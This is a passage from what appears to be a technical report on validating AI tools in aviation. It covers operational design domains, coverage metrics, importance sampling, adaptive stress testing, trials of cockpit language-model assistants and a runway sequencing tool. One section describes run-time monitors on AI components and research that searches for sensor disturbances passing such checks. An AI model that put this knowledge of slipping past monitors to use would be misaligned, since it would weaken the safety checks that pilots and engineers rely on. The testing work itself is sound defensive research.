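In one of the ten cases, an airliner descends from 35,000 feet at 6,000 feet per minute. Rapid descents in the training data nearly always eased off within seconds, so the model predicts a return to about 2,000 feet per minute. At that rate, the airliner would take five and a half minutes to reach 24,000 feet, where another aircraft is about to cross, so the tool shows no conflict. The airliner actually gets there in under two minutes. A simple program that assumed the current rate of descent would continue would do better on this flight, though probably worse on many ordinary ones.

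Errors on unfamiliar inputs also tend to occur in succession. Software often smooths a model's outputs over time so that one bad prediction does little harm. Cima and colleagues note that common smoothing methods assume successive errors are unrelated. Where training data are scarce, one error makes the next more likely, and every update during the emergency descent could be wrong in the same direction.

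Developers can check a model's confidence figures by testing whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. If they are not, developers can rescale the figures using data held back from training. But if that data includes only ten emergency descents among 100,000 flights, the rescaling will mostly reflect ordinary flights.

### Writing an ODD as parameters and ranges

To test a component systematically, developers first have to write down the conditions in which it should work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a table for this. Each row names a condition and gives its permitted values, the distribution of those values, and the sensor that measures them. The team, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried the format on VCAS, an experimental system that uses a neural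 network, a type of learned model, to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. These are some of the rows:

| Condition | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Type of the other aircraft | Aeroplane |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute |
| Difference in altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 feet |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds |
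| GPS error | None |

Engineers often call the extremes of such ranges "edge cases", but *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. It is useful to reserve the term for cases with one condition at its limit, such as an otherwise ordinary encounter in which the other aircraft descends at 5,000 feet per minute. A corner case then has several conditions at their limits at once, such as, for VCAS, two aircraft closing vertically at a combined 10,000 feet per minute with only a few seconds left.

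An aircraft descending at 6,000 feet per minute is outside this ODD, and so is a helicopter. The component should give correct advice in edge and corner cases, but it need not do so outside the ODD. An out-of-distribution input can occur outside the ODD, in an edge or corner case, or well inside the ODD's ranges.

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the table format cannot describe how conditions change over time or express a range that depends on another condition, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules.

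### Measuring coverage

EASA asks in its guidance for test data that cover the whole ODD, but does not specify how to show this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes dividing each ODD parameter's range into bins and checking every combination of bins. Coverage, which must reach 100%, is the number of combinations that contain at least one test case divided by the number that need one.

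They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a similar collision-avoidance system, with a narrower set of ranges:

1. They divided altitude difference into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32, and the time to the closest approach into 60. The system's previous advice had nine possible values. Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 combinations.
2. They ignored the previous advice and kept the other aircraft in level flight, which left 192,000 combinations.
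3. They removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, or were too far apart to come dangerously close in time. With ten seconds left and a maximum closing rate of 3,200 feet per minute, for example, the gap can shrink by only 533 feet. A near-collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, so encounters that start more than about 633 feet apart can be left out.
4. This left 76,416 combinations. Existing test data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

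Even a very large test set can leave most of an operational design domain (ODD) uncovered, as these 1.97 million rows of data did. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because nobody had designed the scenarios to cover the ODD. In practice, the method is useful mainly because it lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

However, even full coverage of the 76,416 combinations would include no encounter with an aircraft in an emergency descent, because the other aircraft always flies level. Restoring the 32 bins for that aircraft's vertical rate would raise the 192,000 combinations to about 6.1 million. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A combination counts as covered once a single test case falls into it, even if the system gave the wrong advice.

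### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage measures only the conditions listed in the table. Under the DLR format, developers assume that any unlisted condition does not affect the system, and they must then check that assumption. Werner and colleagues compared their 16-row ODD for a horizontal version of the system with another group's six-row ODD for the same task. The shorter ODD did not include aircraft type, so a test set could have reached 100% coverage of it with no helicopters or with only helicopters.

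A listed value can also be unrealistic. The zero reaction time in the VCAS table follows earlier research, but a pilot who takes five seconds to respond while descending at 5,000 feet per minute loses another 417 feet.

A model sometimes relies on a feature that its developers would never think to list. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that classified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter with a roughly cone-shaped rotor mount, and the network had apparently learned to associate that shape with helicopters. A table of altitudes, distances and light levels would not include traffic cones. Developers can look for such shortcuts by generating images that produce the strongest "helicopter" response and examining what they contain.

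Other gaps lie in how parts of an operation interact. In *Concept-of-Operations for Testing AI Systems*, Sherry, Shortle and colleagues describe an incident at Munich in which no component failed. A Boeing 777 was making a practice automatic landing. To shorten a queue, the controller had cleared a smaller aircraft to take off from partway along the runway, and that aircraft disturbed the radio signal that guides landings. The 777 followed the deflected signal and touched down beside the runway. The weight on its wheels then disabled the button the crew would have used to go around.

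Sherry and colleagues argue that conventional testing is limited by what engineers can imagine. They propose simulating many interactions quickly, and continuing to do so after a system enters service. This should reveal combinations that nobody considered, but only among the effects that the simulation includes. A simulation could reproduce the Munich event only if someone had modelled how a departing aircraft disturbs the signal.

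### Monte Carlo simulation

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three tasks for which engineers can use a simulation: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

Monte Carlo simulation addresses the last question most directly. The computer draws random situations in realistic proportions, runs the system in each, and counts the failures. For collision avoidance, the situations come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the models used for ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The computer draws a starting position for each aircraft and generates its movements step by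 step.

Rare failures are difficult to measure because they take so many runs. If the true failure probability is *P* and the computer makes *N* runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of *P*, is √((1 − *P*)/(*NP*)). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means a million runs if one encounter in 10,000 ends in failure, and 100 billion runs if one in a billion does.

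Running more simulations also does not correct an unrealistic encounter model. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results for a version of ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. The newer system lowered the probability of a near-collision by 17%, 20% or 54%, depending on the set of simulated encounters used. Katz and colleagues say there may be too little data to build an accurate encounter model for new types of aircraft, so developers have to rely on experts' judgement.

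### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the result. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give the standard formula:

estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

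Here *x* is one simulated situation, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. *p*(*x*) is the situation's real probability, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the computer draws it. The sum runs over all *N* simulated situations.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves an emergency descent, and the conflict-prediction tool fails in 20% of those. The team makes 1,000 runs and draws emergency descents half the time, so about 500 runs contain one and the tool fails in about 100 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is 0.00002, or 2 failures per 100,000 encounters. Plain Monte Carlo simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce 100 such failures.

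The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the team misjudges where the failures are. Suppose the tool also fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, which makes the true rate 3 per 100,000. The 500 ordinary runs will almost certainly contain no failure, so the estimate will miss a third of the risk. If one of those runs does contain a failure, that failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate a hundredfold.

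Computers can search for a good *q* automatically. In the cross-entropy method, the computer draws a batch of situations, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them, and repeats. Kruse and colleagues tested an improved version on a simulated F-16 fighter with software that pulls it out of a dive. The fighter could hit the ground or stall. 202 random numbers described its sensor errors over time, and dangerous combinations are hard to find among so many. On each of five test problems, including the F-16, one or the other of their two variants gave the most accurate estimate.

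Even this may require too many runs if each one takes a long time. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a fast approximate model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next situation to simulate.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system could fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts its later choices to score higher. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X while the system was in development:

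1. The simulation starts with aircraft on courses that could bring them close together.
2. At each step, the search program selects random changes in how the simulated pilots fly, such as a turn or a faster climb.
3. ACAS X responds as it would in flight, and the simulated pilots follow its advice after a delay.
4. The run earns a bonus if it ends in a near-collision. Otherwise it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. Every improbable change also costs points.
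5. The program repeats this many times, concentrating on the choices that have led to high scores.

The penalty for improbable changes matters because a simulated pilot can nearly always cause a collision by swerving at the last second. Each change's penalty is the logarithm of its probability, so the penalties add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability.

With two aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. In one, the aircraft crossed altitudes after ACAS X had issued its advice but before the pilots reacted, so a pilot who then climbed as instructed was climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some happened because all three aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb, and the system instructed them all to fly at the same vertical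 rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The search was trying to cause failures from starting positions that already made them likely, so these percentages are not failure rates. Most of the sequences it found were very improbable. Finding no failure did not prove that an encounter was safe.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether an update to an AI tool has introduced new failures. In the UK flight-planning case, comparing the 2018 software with the 2021 rewrite might have exposed the missing check, but only if the search could generate flight plans with duplicate waypoint codes.

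ACAS X is a precomputed table of advice rather than a neural network, but the search can also test learned models because it needs no access to a system's inner workings. Katz and colleagues list later uses on flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) extends the search to ships. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) trains a related search to add wind, obstacles and network delays when a drone traffic management system is most vulnerable. *RflyUT-Sim* (2025) provides a drone-traffic simulator where testers can add severe weather, flying obstacles and malfunctions.

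The search can also improve estimates of how often failures happen. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses what the search has learned about failures to guide later sampling in a NASA case study on a version of ACAS X for small drones.

These methods cannot prove that failures are absent, but formal verification can, within stated assumptions. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network will always advise a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Such a proof covers only the property checked, and checking becomes difficult for large systems.

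### Simulated pilots and controllers

An agent-based simulation represents each pilot, controller and aircraft as a separate program with its own rules, and the programs respond to one another. A simulated controller might scan each aircraft every 20 seconds, act on most of the tool's flags, and need five seconds to give an instruction. Engineers can then run this simulated controller and the tool together through millions of hours of simulated traffic.

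Simulations often use very simple rules for how people behave. In the ACAS X stress tests, simulated pilots always followed the advice exactly, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. Some of the near-collisions the search found depended on unlikely behaviour, such as a pilot manoeuvring in the wrong direction during those five seconds. Others involved a sudden climb or descent towards nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, the effect of which was not simulated.

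Engineers have plenty of data for modelling routine behaviour, including radar tracks, which reflect controllers' instructions because aircraft under control tend to move in coordinated ways. They have far fewer examples of emergencies, and radar tracks do not record what a controller failed to notice. NASA's pooled miss rates for unexpected events come from pilots using other equipment, so they are at best a rough starting point for estimating how often a controller with a new AI tool would miss such events.

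A human-in-the-loop simulation can give a more relevant but imprecise figure. If 4 of 20 controllers miss the unflagged conflict, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 6% to 44%. Running a computer simulation a million times with a 20% miss rate would give a precise-looking answer that could still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

When engineers do not know how quickly controllers will respond, they learn more by simulating a range of delays than by assuming one. They could run the emergency descent with simulated controllers who respond after 10, 20 or 60 seconds and see which delays bring aircraft too close together. If this happens only when the delay exceeds 40 seconds, a trial with real controllers can concentrate on whether they act within that time. If the delay hardly affects the outcome, the team can use its limited simulator time for another event.

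### Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

Since simulation cannot cover everything, developers often add a run-time monitor, which checks the AI component's inputs or outputs in service. Cima and colleagues describe several types:

- **Range checks** compare measurable conditions, such as altitude, speed or image brightness, with the ODD.
- **Autoencoders** are neural networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike the training data.
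- **Ensembles** run several models on the same input. Strong disagreement between them suggests that it is unfamiliar.

Range checks are easy to understand but miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Autoencoders can respond to subtler differences, but it is harder to determine what they will miss. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and realistic images are a tiny, hard-to-define fraction of all possible images.

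Every monitor needs a threshold, which trades missed alarms against false ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that engineers are choosing between two invented settings:

| Setting | Unfamiliar inputs detected | Unfamiliar inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 4,995 |
| Less sensitive | 60 | 40 | 100 |

At the sensitive setting, about 98% of alarms are false, and controllers would probably start to ignore them. The less sensitive setting misses 40 of the 100 inputs that the monitor should detect. An unfamiliar input also does not always cause an error, so even a correct detection may interrupt good advice.

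Developers can test a monitor by deliberately corrupting the AI component's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) does this for a system that finds points on a runway in camera images. The researchers placed the predicted far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, and a consistency check separated these cases from normal ones. This is encouraging for large errors of that kind, but an abnormal condition could produce errors that look more consistent. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment* (2026), on drone navigation, searches for sensor disturbances that pass such checks and still seriously degrade the mission.

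A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. Cima and colleagues discuss an automated taxiing system that can stop the aircraft when its monitors detect a problem. Stopping may be dangerous on a runway and is impossible in flight. They also warn that recognising danger can be as difficult as the original task, in which case the monitor may be no easier to trust than the component it checks.

For an advisory tool, the usual action is to tell the crew that the tool is unavailable. In Cima and colleagues' hazard assessment of a system that detects nearby aircraft, a complete loss of the system counts as "minor" if the crew receives a warning, but "hazardous" if there is no warning and another aircraft poses a threat. These ratings assume that having the system does not make crews less alert to other traffic. The experiments on overreliance give good reason to doubt this, so developers need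 to test the assumption with pilots, including in runs where the monitor misses the problem.

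## Trials of AI assistants built for emergencies, and why they also need routine tests

Some AI assistants exist only for abnormal conditions, such as an electrical fire or a sudden need to land elsewhere. Their developers test them in staged emergencies but seldom in ordinary flights, while most other trials have the opposite gap. The trials are small, and some have no published results yet, but they show several ways the assistants can fail.

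### Wrong advice that sounds right

In *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), 23 volunteer pilots flew a simulated Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The researchers modelled the flights on two real accidents. They loaded the aircraft to its maximum legal weight and set the temperature to 39°C, which made the air so thin that the aircraft could barely climb.

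Each pilot had one of two assistants, assigned at random. One was a chatbot that used Claude 3 Opus, a large language model from 2024, and answered only when the pilot asked a question. It relied on retrieval-augmented generation: software searched documents, including the aircraft's manuals, for relevant passages and gave them to the model along with the question. The other, LISA, monitored the flight data and issued short alerts unprompted, using rules and machine learning based on reports of past accidents and near-accidents.

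| Scenario and safe outcome | With the chatbot | With LISA |
|---|---|---|
| The engine loses some power at the start, and the pilot rejects the take-off | 0% | 80% |
| The engine works, and the pilot climbs high enough to clear the mountains | 36% | 100% |

In the second scenario, the pilots had to work out that the flaps should stay up for take-off. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly out, but the G36's 419-page handbook specifies flaps up for these conditions. Nine of the 11 pilots with access to the chatbot had lost patience with it by then and did not use it. The other two got the wrong flap advice from it, and both crashed. The advice matched what most of the pilots already believed, so it removed a reason to check the handbook.

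The advice was wrong, but two crashes are weak evidence that it affected the outcome. Five of the nine pilots who didn't use the chatbot also crashed. If someone picked two of the 11 pilots at random, there would be a 38% chance that both were among the seven who crashed.

LISA's results are more impressive, but the test favored it. The pilots knew that the flights recreated real accidents, and LISA draws on accident reports, so it might do worse in an emergency with no close precedent. The percentages also exclude pilots who declined to fly, which was a safe decision in these conditions.

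Claude 3 Opus is far weaker than today's models, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft. No human pilots took part. Each model read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit, on the assumption that a colleague was flying the aircraft. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal in the handbook procedure and never broke a safety rule, even briefly.

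The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the worst in 12.3%. Each model attempted every task three times, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. Across all models, about two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but missed another required step. The same model had often completed that step in another run of the same task. A developer who tests each emergency only once could therefore record a success that the model would not repeat.

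Some of the errors resemble the flap advice. In four of the 12 types of emergency, several models departed from the handbook for the same reason, which was plausible as general knowledge about aviation but wrong for that aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on these tasks, compared with 80% on other tasks that the weakest models found equally hard. A model that was 10 percentage points better overall was typically about 4 points better on these tasks but 12 points better on the rest. General progress in language models may therefore be slow to remove this kind of error.

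Yuan and colleagues gave the models no emergency procedures or checklists to consult. An assistant that can search the handbook would probably do better, but only if the search finds the right passage and the model follows it. The G36 chatbot had the handbook and still gave the wrong flap setting. Developers have also released stronger models since Yuan and colleagues ran their test.

### From the simulator to a Learjet

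Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues at Stanford University built a language-model assistant for a simulated Airbus A320neo (*LeRAAT*, 2025). It starts when the pilot asks for help or the aircraft issues a warning or caution. The software collects warning messages and data on the flight, local weather and nearby runways, then retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals. The model then writes short advice.

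Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two emergencies. In one, fuel was uneven between the wing tanks on a flight from Miami to San Francisco, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the assistant advised the pilot to land because more systems might fail over time.

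All three pilots valued the comparison of airports and wanted the assistant to have more information on runway directions and on official notices about problems such as closed runways. Without those notices, it could recommend an airport that the aircraft cannot use. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, which helps only when the advice is right. Three people are also too few to separate the effect of the tool from differences between pilots.

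The same laboratory later tested an assistant in flight. It runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals when a pilot notices something odd, such as a warning light. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The team wanted to measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of failures that are hard to interpret. The team staged rare and cascading failures in a full-motion simulator because they would be too dangerous in flight.

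In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results, and no paper on them appears to have been published since, so the trial provides no evidence yet on whether the assistant helps. The value of the results will depend partly on how the team ordered the flights. A pilot who repeats a scenario already knows what is wrong, while a pilot who flies two different scenarios may find one easier. One way to balance these effects is to have six pilots fly each of the four combinations of scenario order and assistant order.

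It will also matter whether any pilot received wrong advice. Beach quotes Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, as saying that the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted under pressure. To find out whether pilots trusted the assistant too much, the team would need cases in which it was wrong, which they had worked hard to make rare. If 5% of the answers were wrong and each of the 24 pilots relied on one answer, there would be a 29% chance that none of them received a wrong one. Deliberately planting a few errors would be more informative, and would be safer in the simulator than in a Learjet.

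FlightGlobal describes the participants as test pilot students. By GAMA's ranking, such pilots are better suited to testing an early design than to certification tests of a finished one. The Stanford team has moved on to a version that talks to pilots and can process images. That version will need its own trial, because pilots may find it harder to listen to advice than to read it during a busy radio exchange.

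### Help for a startled pilot

*FOCUS* describes an assistant from the HAIKU project for a pilot who is startled while alone in the cockpit, which can happen after a loud bang they can't yet explain. The assistant slowly brightens and dims the cockpit lighting to set a breathing pace, and it draws attention to information the pilot may have missed.

Five professional pilots tried the assistant in an A320 simulator, in two scenarios designed to startle and surprise them. They considered it a valuable addition to the cockpit. The evaluation was qualitative, so it can guide the design but does not show whether pilots recover faster or make fewer mistakes with the assistant than without it.

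To start automatically, such an assistant must also recognise when a pilot is startled. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* that startle and surprise can affect performance differently but are often hard to tell apart in practice. Heart rate alone may be of little use, because in the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues it rose by about the same amount whether or not the pilots knew that the stall was coming. A gusty but otherwise ordinary landing might also raise it, which could set off the assistant's pulsing lights just before touchdown when the pilot is coping well and does not need them.

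### A finished recommendation or help with thinking

HAIKU's re-routing assistant helps crews who unexpectedly have to choose another airport. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's design reviews, in which a designer, a pilot or controller, an AI developer and a human factors specialist work through 160 questions, some about trust and AI failure. By 2024 the project had applied the method to two of its assistants, one for the cockpit. Reviewers can spot a confusing alert this way before anyone pays for simulator time, but they can't observe what a crew would do with bad advice. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists controlled experiments in both normal and emergency scenarios among HAIKU's aims.

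Designers of diversion assistants also disagree about what the assistant should provide. If it names the best airport, pilots may reason backwards, looking for facts that support the answer they have already seen. If it only points out relevant facts, they may reason forwards from the situation but take longer. In 2024, *Beyond Recommendations* compared these approaches with 32 professional pilots and four versions of one system:

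- **Recommendations.** Once the pilot has selected the type of emergency, the system ranks the airports and recommends up to three.
- **Continuous support.** The system points out possible limitations at nearby airports throughout the flight, including when nothing is wrong, but recommends none of them.
- **Both.** The system gives hints in normal flight and adds recommendations in an emergency.
- **No AI.** The pilot sees a map and a table with the same airport information.

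The researchers expected continuous support to reduce overreliance but slow pilots down, and expected combining it with recommendations to avoid both problems. Pilots with continuous support did think more about matters the system did not cover, and they accepted it better. Adding recommendations led to faster decisions. The evidence on overreliance is much weaker. The confidence interval in the Hanover scenario was wide, and with only 32 pilots across four versions, the study could have missed a large difference in either direction.

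Later work has moved towards assistants that support the whole flight. In September and October 2025, the European JARVIS project tested one called AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. The assistant was active during several phases of flight, including preparations for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions about how to continue the flight. They intend the results to inform plans for airliners with only one pilot at the controls. Unlike a test that begins with an emergency, a trial covering several phases can show whether an assistant distracts pilots from ordinary flying.

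### False alarms on ordinary flights

Pilots could pass LISA's first scenario only by staying on the ground. An assistant that warned against every take-off would have scored 100% if pilots obeyed it. The second scenario partly guarded against this because the pilot had to take off with a working engine, but the conditions were still dangerous. *AeroCopilotBench* has a similar gap. Its developers checked that a program that did nothing would score zero on every task, so the benchmark contains no case where the right response is to leave the aircraft alone.

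This matters because almost every flight is such a case. Suppose that an assistant watches for an event that occurs on 1 in 10,000 flights. It detects 99% of these events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other flights. In a million flights:

1. The event occurs on 100 flights, and the assistant detects it on 99 of them.
2. Nothing is wrong on the other 999,900 flights, and the assistant raises a false alarm on about 1,000 of them.
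3. Pilots therefore receive about 1,099 alarms, of which 99, or 9%, are real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of flights with the event, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result, because false alarms greatly outnumber real ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

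| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

A pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 20 years would, on average, face this event once and receive about ten false alarms. The real alarm could easily come after several false ones, when the pilot has good reason to doubt it. In a simulator trial where half the runs contain the event, 99.9% of the same assistant's alarms would be correct. Quick responses in that trial would therefore be poor evidence of how pilots would respond in service, where most of the alarms are false.

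The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it prompts. Checking a fuel gauge takes a pilot a few seconds. A false warning to stop during a fast take-off run is far more serious, because an aircraft that brakes too late can run off the end of the runway. An assistant that gives such warnings therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only prompts pilots to check a gauge.

Emergency scenarios cannot be used to measure how often an assistant raises false alarms on ordinary flights. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 3,000 ordinary flights without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. That is far too many flights for a trial with pilots, but a computer can replay recorded flights through the assistant. A few simulator runs can then show how pilots react when the assistant raises a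 false alarm on an uneventful flight.

The iPad design has the advantage of avoiding unprompted alarms, because the assistant waits for a question. But pilots also ask about harmless irregularities. An uneven fuel load can mean a leak, as it did in the simulated flight from Miami, or it can mean that one engine has burned slightly more than the other. If the developer tests only leaks, nobody will find out whether the assistant treats every imbalance as a leak and suggests unnecessary diversions. *LeRAAT* can also start by itself when the aircraft issues a warning, so a faulty sensor could activate it.

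### Practising with the assistant in ordinary flight

If an assistant is used only in emergencies, a pilot might need it once in 20 years. The pilot would then have to remember how to use it and decide how far to trust it while dealing with the emergency. Simulator training can help, but it offers only occasional practice.

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, has tried to solve this by adding routine functions to its emergency assistant. The original version of the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System recognises a technical failure, shows how it affects the flight, and rates airports by distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes an added function that monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, sends updates and recommendations, and tracks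 suitable alternative airports.

Ternus argues that regular use would let pilots learn what the system can do and adjust their trust accordingly. Airlines may not want to pay for a tool they hardly ever use, but one that also reduces delays or saves fuel could earn back its cost.

Eighteen pilots tried the extended system in an A320 cockpit simulator. They were willing to use it, and it scored 75.49 on the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and has an average of about 68. The group that saw more detailed explanations did not differ significantly from the other group in how trustworthy they found the system, but in the second session they felt better equipped to judge how far to trust it. The study measured usability and trust in ordinary flight, so the central claim that routine use prepares pilots for an emergency still needs to be tested.

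The claim could be wrong. Regular practice makes the screens familiar, but months of correct updates can also lead pilots to stop checking them. If the system's recommendations are right 99% of the time on ordinary flights and 80% of the time in emergencies, a pilot whose trust matches its routine accuracy will trust it too much when an engine fails. Weather updates also give pilots no practice in spotting a bad airport rating after a technical failure.

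A trial could measure both effects. One group of pilots would use the assistant on ordinary simulated flights over several weeks, while another would receive only the standard training. Both groups would then face two emergencies, in varying order. The assistant would give good advice in one and bad advice in the other. The bad advice could be to divert to an airport whose only long runway has just closed, which the pilots could discover by reading the airport notices. If routine use helps, the practised pilots should find the information they need faster than the other group, without accepting the bad advice more often.

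## A worked case: the runway sequencing assistant for Alicante tower

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. Unlike the emergency assistants, it deals mainly with busy routine traffic. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes HAIKU's tower assistant as a tool to help with routine and repetitive tasks. ISA is still a prototype, but Stroeve and colleagues report its evaluation in enough detail to show which cells of the test grid have evidence.

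### How ISA works

Tower controllers see each flight as an electronic strip on a screen, and ISA adds a number showing the flight's place in the order. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe the calculation:

1. A machine-learning model estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. It uses data such as the aircraft's position and speed, which arrive every second.
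2. An optimiser, which is conventional mathematical software, combines these estimates with taxi times, departure slots and the required spacing between flights. It finds the order in which the last aircraft finishes with the runway as early as possible.
3. A set of fixed rules produces a short explanation.

The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic from training sessions, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 take-offs. The model has two versions, one for each runway direction.

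Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes ISA as a neural network, but the landing-time model uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts its inputs by thresholds, so it treats an aircraft faster than any in its training data much like the fastest one it was trained on. Unusually fast arrivals are therefore good cases to check for errors. The optimiser contains no machine learning, but it can still produce a bad landing order if it receives a wrong landing time.

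In the developers' example, a KLM flight is due to take off before a British Airways flight lands. ISA detects that the British Airways aircraft is approaching too fast while it is still too far out for a controller to normally notice. ISA moves the landing ahead of the take-off, and the numbers on the strips start to blink.

To reject the change, the controller selects the KLM flight and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA restores the old order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. Neither accepting nor rejecting the change requires a button press. The pilots do nothing new until the controller speaks to them.

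This design saves effort, but it makes the tool harder to test. The session log looks the same whether the controller agreed with the change or never saw it. To tell these apart, testers have to ask the controller or track the controller's gaze.

The standard explanation gives the time when the flight is expected to use the runway and, after a change, names the other flight involved. The designers allow up to ten seconds for reading it, which is as long as the blinking lasts. A more detailed explanation, also available during the session, can take up to a minute to read. A log of all the changes, meant for review afterwards, takes one to five minutes. None of them shows how uncertain the landing time is, so an estimate that is off by 40 seconds looks the same as an accurate one.

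### What the HAZOP found

Before the main trial, six people spent a day in Madrid looking for ways in which ISA could fail. The group consisted of a chairman and a secretary with human factors experience, the manager responsible for ISA, who was also a tower supervisor, and three controllers who had used ISA in an earlier simulation. They considered three scenarios:

- ISA suggests a new order in normal traffic, and the controller has to accept or reject it. The group spent most of its time on this one because it would happen most often.
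- One controller hands over to another while ISA is running.
- An aircraft goes around, and the controller has to reorder all the traffic, with or without ISA.

In the first scenario, the group compared a missed alert with a false one. If ISA does not detect that an aircraft is catching up with the one ahead, the controller is still responsible for watching for this, and the crew may notice during their landing checks. The group expected the controller to reorder the traffic, though perhaps a little late because of having come to rely on ISA.

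The group judged a false alert to be more serious. ISA would then change an order that had been fine, and the new order could be dangerous or lead to a go-around. Controllers and pilots might lose trust in the tool, and controllers would lose time working out what was wrong.

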